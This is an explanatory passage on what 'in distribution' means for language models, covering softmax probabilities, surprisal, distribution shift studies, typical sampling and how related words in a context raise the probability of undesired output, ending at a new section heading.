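# What "in distribution" means for a language model's outputs, and how related words in the prompt make undesired output more likely

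## What probability distribution does a language model define?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and returns a probability for every unit of text that could come next. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on very large amounts of text. To produce a reply, software picks the next unit according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a unit that marks the end. Chance therefore partly determines whether a given word appears in a reply, and the word's probability depends on all the text before it. People who work with these models call prompts and replies "in distribution" or "out of distribution". These terms have several senses, and this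 report starts with the distribution that the model itself computes.

### Tokens and context

The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often with a space attached. Most common English words are single tokens, while text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary.

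The context is all the text a model receives as input when it chooses the next token. In a chat, it usually begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets the assistant's role and rules and which the user does not normally see. The conversation follows, with any documents the user has supplied, and then the model's own output so far. Each word the model produces becomes context for the next step, just like the words the user typed. The weights stay fixed throughout, so a different prompt changes the probabilities only by changing the network's input.

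### From logits to probabilities

For every token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

P(token) = exp(logit of the token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

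The results are all positive and add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work this out for a toy vocabulary of four words after the context "So long and thanks for". Now suppose that one more sentence stands in front of that context: "The airline wrote to the passengers who had waited until morning." "Your patience" has become an obvious way to go on. In a real network all the logits would move, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if the extra sentence raises the logit of "your" by 2 and leaves the other three alone. (The figures with the extra sentence are invented.)

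| Next word | Logit | Probability | Logit with extra sentence | Probability with extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.56 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.04 |

Each figure in the probability columns is the conditional probability the model assigns to a continuation given a particular context. "All" loses about half of its probability even though its logit stays the same, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four logits would not change them.

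The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because the exponential of a number is never zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this includes tokens that would be absurd continuations. Training can make the probability of an unwanted word very small, but it can't reduce it to zero.

### The probability of a whole text

The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

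P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the toy example, without the airline sentence, "all" has probability 0.44. Jurafsky and Martin give "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in the context, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calculates the probability of a complete sentence with a bigram model, which is much simpler than a large language model. It uses only the preceding word to predict the next, and gets its probabilities by counting. The counts come from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. For "I want English food", the factors are 0.25 (a sentence starts with "I"), 0.33 ("want" after "I"), 0.0011 ("English" after "want"), 0.5 ("food" after "English") and 0.68 (the sentence ends after "food"). Multiplying them gives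 the sentence a probability of 0.000031. The calculation is the same for a large language model, except that each factor depends on all the preceding text.

The last factor is the probability of an end marker, which is included in the vocabulary so that the language model defines a single distribution over texts of all lengths. Without it, the probabilities of all two-word sentences would add up to 1, those of all three-word sentences would also add up to 1, and there would be a separate distribution for every length. Given any context, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation.

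That distribution is too large to write out in full. The course slides *N-gram Language Models* (2026) put the number of possible ten-word sentences at about 10⁴⁷ for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The network computes the distribution one step at a time, along whatever text it is given, so the exact probability of one particular reply is easy to calculate. But the probability that a reply will mention a competitor's product, for example, is a sum over an enormous number of possible replies, and in practice people estimate it by drawing samples.

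### Odds, log-odds and surprisal

Probabilities are an awkward scale for comparing rare events, and three other scales are in common use.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the same event has log-odds of −1.39. To go back from log-odds L to a probability, compute 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−L)). Log-odds suit language models because they move in step with logits. In the table the logit of "your" rises by 2 while the others stay put, and its log-odds rise by exactly 2 as well, from −1.75 to 0.25. Its odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4. (Statisticians also use "logit" as a name for log-odds, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, do so too. The score a network gives to a single token is a different quantity, though the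 difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.)

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1/8 is a surprisal of 3 bits, and each bit less doubles the probability. Because the probabilities of successive words multiply, their surprisals add, so we can see how much each word contributes to a text's surprisal. "I want English food" has a surprisal of about 15 bits, and nearly 10 of those come from the word "English". A context that made "English" an expected word would make the whole sentence far more probable, even if the probabilities of the other words stayed the same.

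Suppose a phrase that a developer does not want appears in 0.00001 of replies, and an addition to the context raises this to 0.001. The odds rise about a hundredfold, from 1:99,999 to 1:999. Log-odds rise from −11.5 to −6.9, and surprisal falls from 16.6 bits to 10. These are all large changes, but someone who compares twenty replies with the addition and twenty without it will almost certainly not see the phrase, because even at the higher rate the chance of it appearing at least once in twenty replies is 2%. At that rate, it takes about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A service that sends a million replies a day would go from about ten appearances a day to about a thousand.

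A probability of 0.001 also means something different per token than per reply. If the phrase had a 0.001 chance of appearing at each token, and the chances were independent, a 500-token reply would contain it about 39% of the time.

### What sampling settings change

The network outputs only probabilities, and a separate step called decoding picks the token. The simplest method samples at random from these probabilities unchanged, so in the toy example without the airline sentence, "your" is picked 15% of the time. Most deployed systems adjust the probabilities before picking a token.

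The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 increases the differences between the tokens' probabilities, and one above 1 reduces them. For the four words without the extra sentence, Jurafsky and Martin get probabilities of 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, and at 10 the four probabilities are almost equal. Temperature also changes how large a context's effect appears. The airline sentence raises the probability of "your" from 0.15 to 0.56 at a temperature of 1, and from 0.07 to 0.79 at 0.5, though the logits are the same at both temperatures.

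Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because text produced by plain sampling from GPT-2 became incoherent. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together are drawn too often.

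With a threshold of 0.75 and no airline sentence, "all" and "the" have a combined probability of 0.77, so "your" is never sampled. With the airline sentence, only "your" and "all" remain, and "your" is sampled 71% of the time. Someone who looked only at the output would think the sentence had turned an impossible word into the most likely one, but the network had already given "your" a probability of 0.15 without the sentence. Outputs can also understate a context's effect. A context may raise a word's probability a hundredfold but leave the word below the cutoff, in which case no number of samples will reveal the change.

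Neither setting changes what the network computes for a given context, but both affect which token is added to the context, and the network computes all later probabilities from the resulting text.

### Pretraining and post-training

Most of the distribution comes from pretraining. Developers run the network over ordinary text, mostly from the web, and at each position compare its probabilities with the actual next token. The penalty is that token's surprisal, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and other parameters, and according to Jurafsky and Martin, its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which gives high probability to whatever tends to follow similar contexts in the kind of text it was trained on. That may not be what a user wants. Hewitt's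 *Postraining I*, a lecture note from Columbia University, uses the example "What year was Columbia University founded?" A likely continuation is another similar question, as in a list of quiz questions, even if the model's weights encode the right date. If the prompt begins with a line that asks the same question about Harvard and answers it with a year, a year becomes a likely continuation.

Post-training is the further training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid undesired content. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, but apply the penalty only to the response. In preference alignment, people or another model choose the better of two responses, and training raises the probability of the chosen one and lowers that of the other. Many developers add reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs,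 on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics. Post-training can have a large effect with little data. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction set made models substantially less harmful. The resulting model is still a network that computes logits over a vocabulary. A refusal is a continuation that has become very probable in certain contexts, and the continuations it displaced keep the remaining probability.

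### How far apart two distributions are

Comparing a model before and after post-training, or the same model with and without some sentence in the context, calls for a measure of the difference between two whole distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits of surprisal that outcomes drawn from P have under Q compared with P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the four words, with P as the distribution after the airline sentence and Q as the one before, it is 0.66 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.53 bits, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people often call it one.

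Pretraining reduces the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. The average penalty is this divergence plus the entropy of the text, which is the average surprisal that even a perfect model would have and which training can't reduce. In post-training, developers often add a KL divergence penalty to keep the model close to its reference model, the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

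The average is taken over outcomes drawn from P, so rare outcomes carry little weight in it. The phrase that went from one reply in a hundred thousand to one in a thousand adds about 0.005 bits of divergence, if all other replies keep their relative proportions. Two distributions can therefore be very close by this measure even when one output is a hundred times more likely under one than under the other.

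## What do people mean when they call a prompt or an output "in distribution"?

The phrase comes from machine learning on labelled data, where a developer fits a model to a training set and then measures its errors on a test set. Most theorems that relate training error to test error assume that both sets come from the same probability distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x, y), is the same in testing as in training, and out of distribution when it differs. People now also use the phrase for language models' prompts and outputs, often without saying which distribution they mean.

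### Covariate, label and concept shift

A difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets in use is a distribution shift. The joint probability can be split into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. Suppose a broadband company uses a classifier to label each customer message (x) as a complaint or not (y).

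In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the company starts selling to students, who write shorter messages with more slang. A person would still give each message the same label, but the classifier now has to label wording that was uncommon in its training data.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a network failure raises complaints from 10% of messages to 60%, but complaints are still worded the same way. Suppose the word "again" occurs in 30% of complaints and 5% of other messages. Before the failure, 40% of messages with "again" were complaints, and afterwards 90% are. A classifier that learned the old figure will now miss many complaints.

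Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). The company decides that a request for a refund counts as a complaint, so the same message gets a different label. The new messages may look exactly like the old ones, but the classifier will still mislabel some of them.

These names are not fully settled. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists all three and uses "semantic shift" only for a change in some side condition while the task stays the same. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for what Zhao calls concept shift, and also for the appearance of categories that were missing from the training data. Saying which factor has changed is safer. Zhao also warns that a name doesn't show that the supposedly fixed factor is fixed, and that this has to be checked separately.

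Whether a prompt or an output is in distribution can be hard to check, because some shifts can't be seen in the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point to facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and to details in the text that a model's numerical representation loses. For example, "The service was quite good" is praise from most American customers and often faint criticism from British ones. If a company gains British customers, the right label for that sentence changes, although neither group has changed how it writes. This is a covariate shift if the input includes the writer's nationality, and a concept shift if the input is the text alone. The usual corrections adjust only for what the representation captures, so they can overestimate how well a model will perform.

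For a language model, x is the context and y is the continuation. New kinds of users cause a covariate shift, and a change to the developer's policy on what the assistant may discuss causes a concept shift.

### Rare text and text outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. People call an input "out of distribution" both when it is outside the support of the training distribution and when it is within the support but rare, though these are different problems.

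Training data alone can't determine the right answer outside the support. Zhao proves this by comparing two hypothetical worlds that are identical except in a region that occurs in use but never in training, where every label in one world is the opposite of the label in the other. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any learning method produces the same classifier in both. Each of its answers in the region is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rate there is at least 50% in one of them. To do better, the developer needs an assumption that links the region to the training data.

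If a kind of input is rare in training but not absent, the developer can give its examples more weight. Suppose one training message in 10,000 is in Welsh, and one message in 100 will be in Welsh after the company expands. The developer can then count each Welsh training message a hundred times. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It works only if any text that can appear in use had some probability of appearing in training, a condition Lin and colleagues call overlap. Otherwise, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Even with overlap, weighting can help little. A training set of 50,000 messages would contain about five in Welsh, and the classifier's treatment of Welsh would depend on those five.

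Also, a finite sample isn't enough to tell the two cases apart with certainty. If 6 in every 100,000 messages were Welsh, a sample of 50,000 messages would still contain no Welsh ones about 5% of the time.

A language model's softmax probabilities are never zero, so every possible text is within the support of the model's distribution unless a decoding rule such as top-p sampling excludes it. When people say that an output is "outside the model's distribution", they can only mean that it is very improbable. Training data, however, can lack some kinds of text entirely.

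### Four meanings for language models

People who work with language models use "in distribution" in at least four ways. Suppose the broadband company now runs a customer-service assistant on a large language model. A customer pastes in the transcript of an angry voicemail he left last week, which contains a swear word, and asks the assistant to repeat one sentence exactly so that he can confirm it for his complaint. The assistant repeats the sentence, swear word included. Whether this was in distribution depends on the comparison. (The figures are invented.)

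| What is compared | With which distribution | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Text used in pretraining | In: web forums are full of angry complaints, and people quote them |
| The prompt | Prompts used in post-training | Out, if the developer used mostly polite questions about bills and routers |
| The output | The model's probabilities given this context | In: when the reply reaches that point, the swear word has a probability of 0.7 |
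| The output | The model's output over ordinary use | Out: about 8 replies in a million contain a swear word |

The same word can have a probability of 0.7 in one reply and be very rare across all replies, because the overall rate is an average over contexts. Suppose ten conversations in a million include a request like this one, and the assistant swears eight times across the million. About seven of the eight swear words come from those ten conversations. A company that tested the assistant on ordinary questions would see no swearing and might conclude that the model "doesn't swear". That would be a fair description of its ordinary output, but the company would have learned little about the model's conditional probabilities, which earlier text in the context can change a lot, as the next section explains.

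A prompt can also resemble the pretraining data but not the post-training data. For example, the base model was trained on a lot of angry text, so it can continue such text fluently. If post-training included few examples of how an assistant should handle angry text, the developer has less reason to expect the trained behaviour to carry over. Someone who says that an angry prompt is "in distribution, so the model will be fine" may therefore be wrong about how the model will behave, even if it responds fluently.

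Even "the distribution of pretraining text" is ambiguous. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that accounts of language models often use one symbol for three distributions. The first is the distribution of the language, in which a passage's probability is its relative frequency among all the passages of that length that people produce. The second is the distribution of the corpus, the documents that the developer collected. The third is the model's distribution. Unless somebody posted the customer's transcript online, its probability is zero in the corpus. Its probability in the language is tiny but positive, and anyone with access to the logits can calculate its probability under the model. Training moves the model's distribution towards that of the corpus, but the training penalty does not measure how close it comes to that of the language.

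Nearly every long prompt is absent from the corpus in this strict sense, so in practice people ask whether a prompt resembles the training text, and the answer depends on how they measure resemblance. None of these distributions measures truth. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct". A common mistake is well inside the distribution of the language, unlike a true sentence that nobody has thought of writing.

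The term is similarly ambiguous for outputs. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes a language model both as a distribution over complete texts and as a process that produces one token after another. The choice matters when someone calls an output improbable. If the tokens of a 60-token reply average one bit of surprisal each, the tokens were fairly predictable on average, but the complete reply has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. Almost every long reply has a probability that small, so a low probability alone does not make a reply unusual.

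### Testing whether a prompt resembles pretraining text

A researcher can't show that a prompt is unlike anything in the pretraining data without knowing what that data contains. Zhao describes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture of many sources and notes that the mixture is usually opaque, so nobody outside the company that trained the model can say exactly which kinds of text it covers. A model that does well on a supposedly new test may have been trained on something very similar. Trillions of tokens of web text probably also include some examples of almost any style, dialect or mistake a researcher could think of.

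One way around this is to train a small model from scratch on text whose contents are known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *At the Edge of Understanding* with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so a model trained only on them should have had practically no exposure to typos. They trained an eight-layer, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of the stories, then gave it stories in which a chosen share of the words each had one typo that didn't change the word's length. They made each token a single character because, with ordinary tokens, a typo can also change how a word splits into tokens, and they could not have told the two effects apart.

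Suresh and colleagues then looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside the network. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of 512 numbers. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct that list by combining a few of 4,096 learned patterns, called features. Features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a part of speech. An unfamiliar input should need more features to describe it than one that resembles the training text. They counted how many different features became active over each story, using 50 stories and 50 random placements of typos at each typo rate. The count rose almost in a straight line with the share of misspelled words. In the sixth layer, it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo than for clean text.

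This is about as clean a case of unfamiliar input as anyone can construct for a language model, and the change is gradual, with no sharp boundary. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "spurious concepts", but they measured only the number of active features, which doesn't show that the model had become confused about the stories. They had also trained the autoencoder only on clean stories, so typos were new to it as well as to the model, and some of the increase may come from the autoencoder.

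They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave it to larger models. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and to 68.8% when 75% of the words had typos. GPT-5-thinking-nano, which works through a problem in text before it answers, fell from 91.3% to 86.5% at the 5% level, even though most of its reasoning mentioned the typos. The web is full of typos, so they were almost certainly not new to these three models. The questions may still have been unfamiliar in some weaker way (exam questions are usually well edited), or the typos may have removed information the models needed. The controlled experiment can better separate the effects of unfamiliar text from those of damaged text, but it used a model thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

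### Measuring shifts in what users ask

Post-training prompts are easier to study, because a researcher can post-train an open model on a known set of prompts and then test it on a different set. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did this on a large scale with a framework called LENS. Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept the opening message of each conversation, if it was in English, and the reply.

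They divided the prompts by time, by user and by place. The time split has twelve consecutive periods, which they call months. The user split has eight groups, based on how early people had joined and how many queries they sent per day. The place split has nine groups, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They used these splits to build 192 pairs, each with a training set from one part of the data and a test set from another. For example, a model might be trained on the first few months and tested on a later one, or trained on Tokyo and tested on California.

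For every pair of training and test sets, the researchers compared two models fine-tuned from the same base model. One was fine-tuned on the training set and the other, the oracle, on different prompts from the same part of the data as the test prompts. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. Because the two models shared their pretraining, a consistent difference had to come from the fine-tuning data. With 27 training sets and three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B), they trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts in total and tested them on 57,600.

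On average, the models trained on other data lost 73% of these comparisons. When the shift was between groups of users, they lost 88%. They also lost more often as the time between the training and test prompts increased. One Qwen2.5-7B model, trained on the earliest months and tested on month 7, lost 53% of its comparisons with the oracle, tied 15% and won about a third.

The figures show that answers were reliably better when the fine-tuning prompts came from the same months, users or places as the test prompts, but a loss rate of 73% doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%. Two equally good models would each lose half the comparisons if there were no ties, and a small but consistent advantage, such as a style the judge prefers, could produce a high loss rate.

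Seegmiller and Preum also measured how similar the sets of prompts were using MAUVE, which converts texts into numerical vectors and estimates how much two collections overlap. A score near 1 means the collections are very similar, and one near 0 means they have little in common. The average was 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places. A score of 0.05 is surprisingly low for English prompts to the same service. Some of the difference may be between individuals rather than places, because WildChat identifies users only by IP address, and a few people who send many similar prompts could account for much of a city's data.

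The models in this study were small, and each learned to follow instructions from one narrow slice of WildChat. Commercial developers post-train on a much wider range of prompts, so their models' performance may well drop less when the users change. But those models also have many more kinds of user, and their developers also struggle to know which kinds of request their training left out. These gaps matter most in training to avoid harmful content, which a later section covers.

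### The most probable text is not typical

So far "likely under a distribution" and "typical of it" have gone together. For long texts they come apart, and Aboulalaâ shows why with a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. On every toss heads is the better guess, so the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would suspect that the coin was more biased than that. The arithmetic for three kinds of sequence is as follows:

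| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Surprisal in bits | Number of such sequences | Chance of getting one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.2 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 90 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 46.9 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 13% |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵³ | 173.7 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | practically zero |

The sequence of 100 heads is more than three billion times as probable as any one sequence with 90 heads. But there are 17 trillion sequences with 90 heads and only one with 100 heads. About 94% of the time, the number of heads is between 85 and 95.

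In information theory, a sequence is typical when its surprisal per symbol is close to the entropy, which is the average surprisal. For this coin the entropy is 0.469 bits per toss, or 46.9 bits for 100 tosses. A sequence with 50 heads has a surprisal far above that and the sequence of 100 heads has one far below it, so both are atypical.

The same thing happens with text. If software searches for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one, the result is often bland or repeats in a loop, which Aboulalaâ calls the "likelihood trap". People use a surprising word every so often, and a text without any is as odd as a run of 100 heads. *Locally Typical Sampling* builds on this idea with a decoding method that, as Aboulalaâ describes it, keeps the tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy of the next-token distribution. In the previous section's example, where four words could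 follow "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.75 bits. "The" has a surprisal of 1.61 bits and "all" has 1.17, so a strict enough threshold would keep "the" and drop "all", even though "all" is the most probable of the four.

The customer-service assistant's single most probable reply is therefore a bad guide to what it usually does. A stock apology might be more probable than any other reply and still make up a tiny share of the output. Similarly, when the company worries about undesired content, it is concerned with the combined probability of all the replies that contain a swear word.

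To find out what is typical of a model, people usually draw samples from it. Some leave the context empty except for the marker that opens every text. With a base model, this gives a rough impression of the training data. The most probable text from an empty context is a multiple-choice arithmetic question for Meta's Llama 3 8B base model, and a list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma, for a base model from the French company Mistral. The arithmetic question suggests that Meta included test-like material in pretraining, but this is weak evidence, partly because the most probable text may not be typical of the distribution. Many random samples would be more informative, but even those would not show how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, where the context always contains a system prompt and a customer's message. Showing that requires contexts from real conversations or something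 close to them.

### Why likelihood is a poor detector of unfamiliar input

A test that treats a prompt as out of distribution when the model gives it a probability below some threshold can miss unusual prompts. In the coin example, a threshold that rejects improbable sequences will always accept 100 heads, however strange that result is. Similarly, a prompt that repeats one phrase two hundred times would get a low average surprisal after the first few repetitions, though few users send such prompts.

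Familiar text can also be improbable. Phone numbers are very common on the web, but one with ten random digits has a surprisal of at least 33 bits, even under a perfect model, because nobody can predict the digits. A low probability alone therefore doesn't show whether a text is of an unfamiliar kind or is of a familiar kind and contains a lot of information.

A likelihood ratio would be more useful than likelihood alone. It measures how many times more probable the text is under one hypothesis about its origin than under another. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) points out that a detector of AI-written text should compare the text's probability if an AI wrote it with its probability if a person did. Detectors that rely on absolute likelihood use only the probability under some outside language model, so they rank texts by how ordinary they look to that model and give fluent, formal human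 writing a high AI score. Editing human texts to make them more ordinary raised their AI scores, while editing news articles that were already ordinary had almost no effect. The study is about authorship, but a familiarity test based on likelihood alone also lacks a second probability to compare against.

Another common test uses the probability of the top answer. If a classifier gives its best label a probability of only 0.3, the input may be unlike anything in its training data. Zhao calls this test a useful baseline but not a sufficient safeguard. Softmax probabilities show how the options compare with one another but not whether any of them fits. On a strange input, one logit may happen to be far above the rest, and the classifier then gives that label a high probability even though it may not fit.

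Some detectors use the energy score instead, which is based on the sum that the softmax divides by:

E = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all options)

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that the softmax discards. In some settings, familiar inputs have lower energies than unfamiliar ones, and a developer can set a threshold between them. Choosing the threshold requires examples that represent real use, so the developer still needs to know what real use will look like.

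Zhao also separates detecting unfamiliar inputs from handling them well. For example, a system that refused every message in Welsh because the language was unfamiliar would be detecting those inputs well, but it wouldn't help the customers who wrote them.

### Estimating text and predicting a good response

An output can also be likely in one sense and not in another because people use language models for different tasks. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish two such tasks and argue that the ideal probabilities for one are wrong for the other. In distribution estimation, the goal is to reproduce the frequencies of some source, such as the text on the web, while in response prediction it is to give the best answer.

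They too use a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has to guess the next toss should say "heads" every time, and it will be right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" in only 60% of its answers, to match the coin, it would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The ideal predictor therefore gives "heads" a probability of 1 rather than 0.6. A model that has only learned to continue text would instead reflect how often people write that a coin came up heads, which may be more often than coins land that way.

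Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that a model's probabilities might represent: how people continue a text (the completion distribution), what the best response would be (the response distribution), and how often things happen in the world (the event distribution). They cite Paik and colleagues' finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. For event probabilities, they think it is best to ask the model to state a probability in words, though they note that these answers are also biased.

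Wagner and Abend use the distinction to criticise earlier research. Hu and Levy, for example, compared the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability when a prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. They treated a difference between the two as a failure of the model. Wagner and Abend reply that we should expect one. After the plain text, the probability of "are" should match how often it comes next in such sentences. The question has one best answer, and if that answer is "are", a good model should give it a probability close to 1.

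Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiments. They acknowledge that real tasks do not divide so neatly. A request for a poem or a name for a cat has many good answers, and a user who asks twice probably wants two different ones. The distinction is still useful for the customer-service assistant. Suppose that 20% of the replies to angry posts on a web forum contain a swear word. A model that estimates forum text should give swearing a probability of 0.2. An assistant meant to give a customer the best reply should give it a probability close to zero, regardless of how often people swear on the forum. Someone who says that swearing is "in distribution" for angry conversations is talking about estimating text, while the company is interested in giving the best reply.

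Real assistants are somewhere between the two, because pretraining is distribution estimation and post-training moves the model towards response prediction. Wagner and Abend point out that if only the reward counted, the best policy would be to put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this. The penalty has uses such as keeping the text fluent, but it also means that the assistant's probabilities still depend partly on what people tend to write in similar contexts, including things a company would not want its assistant to repeat.

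## Why does earlier text make related text more likely?

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of source, such as manuals, novels, court judgments and web forum arguments, and each kind has its own vocabulary. The first few lines of a document are therefore evidence of what kind it is, and so of which words will come later. A network has to use this evidence to predict the next token well. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much earlier text changes an ideal predictor's probabilities for later text, and they have compared real models with that ideal.

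### The context as evidence about its source

Suppose that all the training text comes from two sources, a help desk and a crude forum. The help desk supplies 99.9% of the text and the forum 0.1%, so before any words have appeared the sources have weights of 0.999 and 0.001. A certain swear word has a probability of 0.02 at each position in forum text and 0.000001 in help-desk text. (The figures are invented.) The word's probability at the start of a text of unknown origin is the weighted average:

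0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.000021

About 95% of this comes from the forum, even though the forum supplies only a thousandth of the text.

Once some words have appeared, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each source:

P(forum | words) = P(words | forum) × P(forum) ÷ P(words)

The same rule holds for the help desk, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(words):

P(forum | words) ÷ P(help desk | words) = [P(forum) ÷ P(help desk)] × [P(words | forum) ÷ P(words | help desk)]

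The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the words are independent within each source, the likelihood ratio of the passage is the product of the likelihood ratios of its words.

If the context contains three words that are each five times more likely on the forum than at the help desk, their joint likelihood ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Inoffensive words such as "lol", "mate" and "anyone" might qualify. A ratio of 125 raises the odds of the forum from about 0.001 to 0.125, which gives the forum a weight of 0.125 ÷ 1.125, or about 11%. The swear word's probability becomes 0.111 × 0.02 + 0.889 × 0.000001, or 0.0022, which is 106 times what it was.

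| Forum-like words in the context | Weight of the forum | Probability of the swear word | Multiple of the starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.000021 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.00010 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.00049 | 23 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0022 | 106 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.015 | 722 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.020 | 950 |

The word's probability within each source stays the same throughout, and only the weights of the sources change. The forum's log-odds start at −6.91, and each forum-like word adds 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5), so the forum becomes more likely than the help desk with the fifth word. When converted to probabilities, these equal steps trace an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near its upper limit.

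Words that are more likely at the help desk, such as those in a polite system prompt, lower the odds of the forum. A word that is five times more likely at the help desk cancels one that is five times more likely on the forum. Words that are equally likely in both sources have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however many there are.

The swear word itself is by far the strongest evidence for the forum, with a likelihood ratio of 20,000. A single occurrence raises the forum's weight from 0.1% to 95%. It also raises the probability that the next word is the same swear word to 0.019, about 900 times its starting value. The arithmetic is the same whether a user typed the word or the model produced it, because the model's output becomes part of its context.

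Treating the words as independent usually exaggerates the effect. If the three forum-like words form a stock phrase, the first word makes the other two nearly certain in either source. The whole phrase then has a likelihood ratio of about 5, and the forum's weight rises to only 0.5%. The exact calculation uses the probability of each word given the source and all the words before it.

The derivation describes the text, which in real training data has countless overlapping sources. A network need not contain anything that corresponds to a list of them. The derivation applies to a model to the extent that pretraining has brought the model's conditional probabilities close to those of the text, because an ideal predictor of mixed text would have to give these probabilities however it worked internally. Post-training then changes the weights again and may leave some kinds of text with a very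 small weight. A later section covers a theorem about how context can affect behaviours with such small weights.

### Recognising a task from examples

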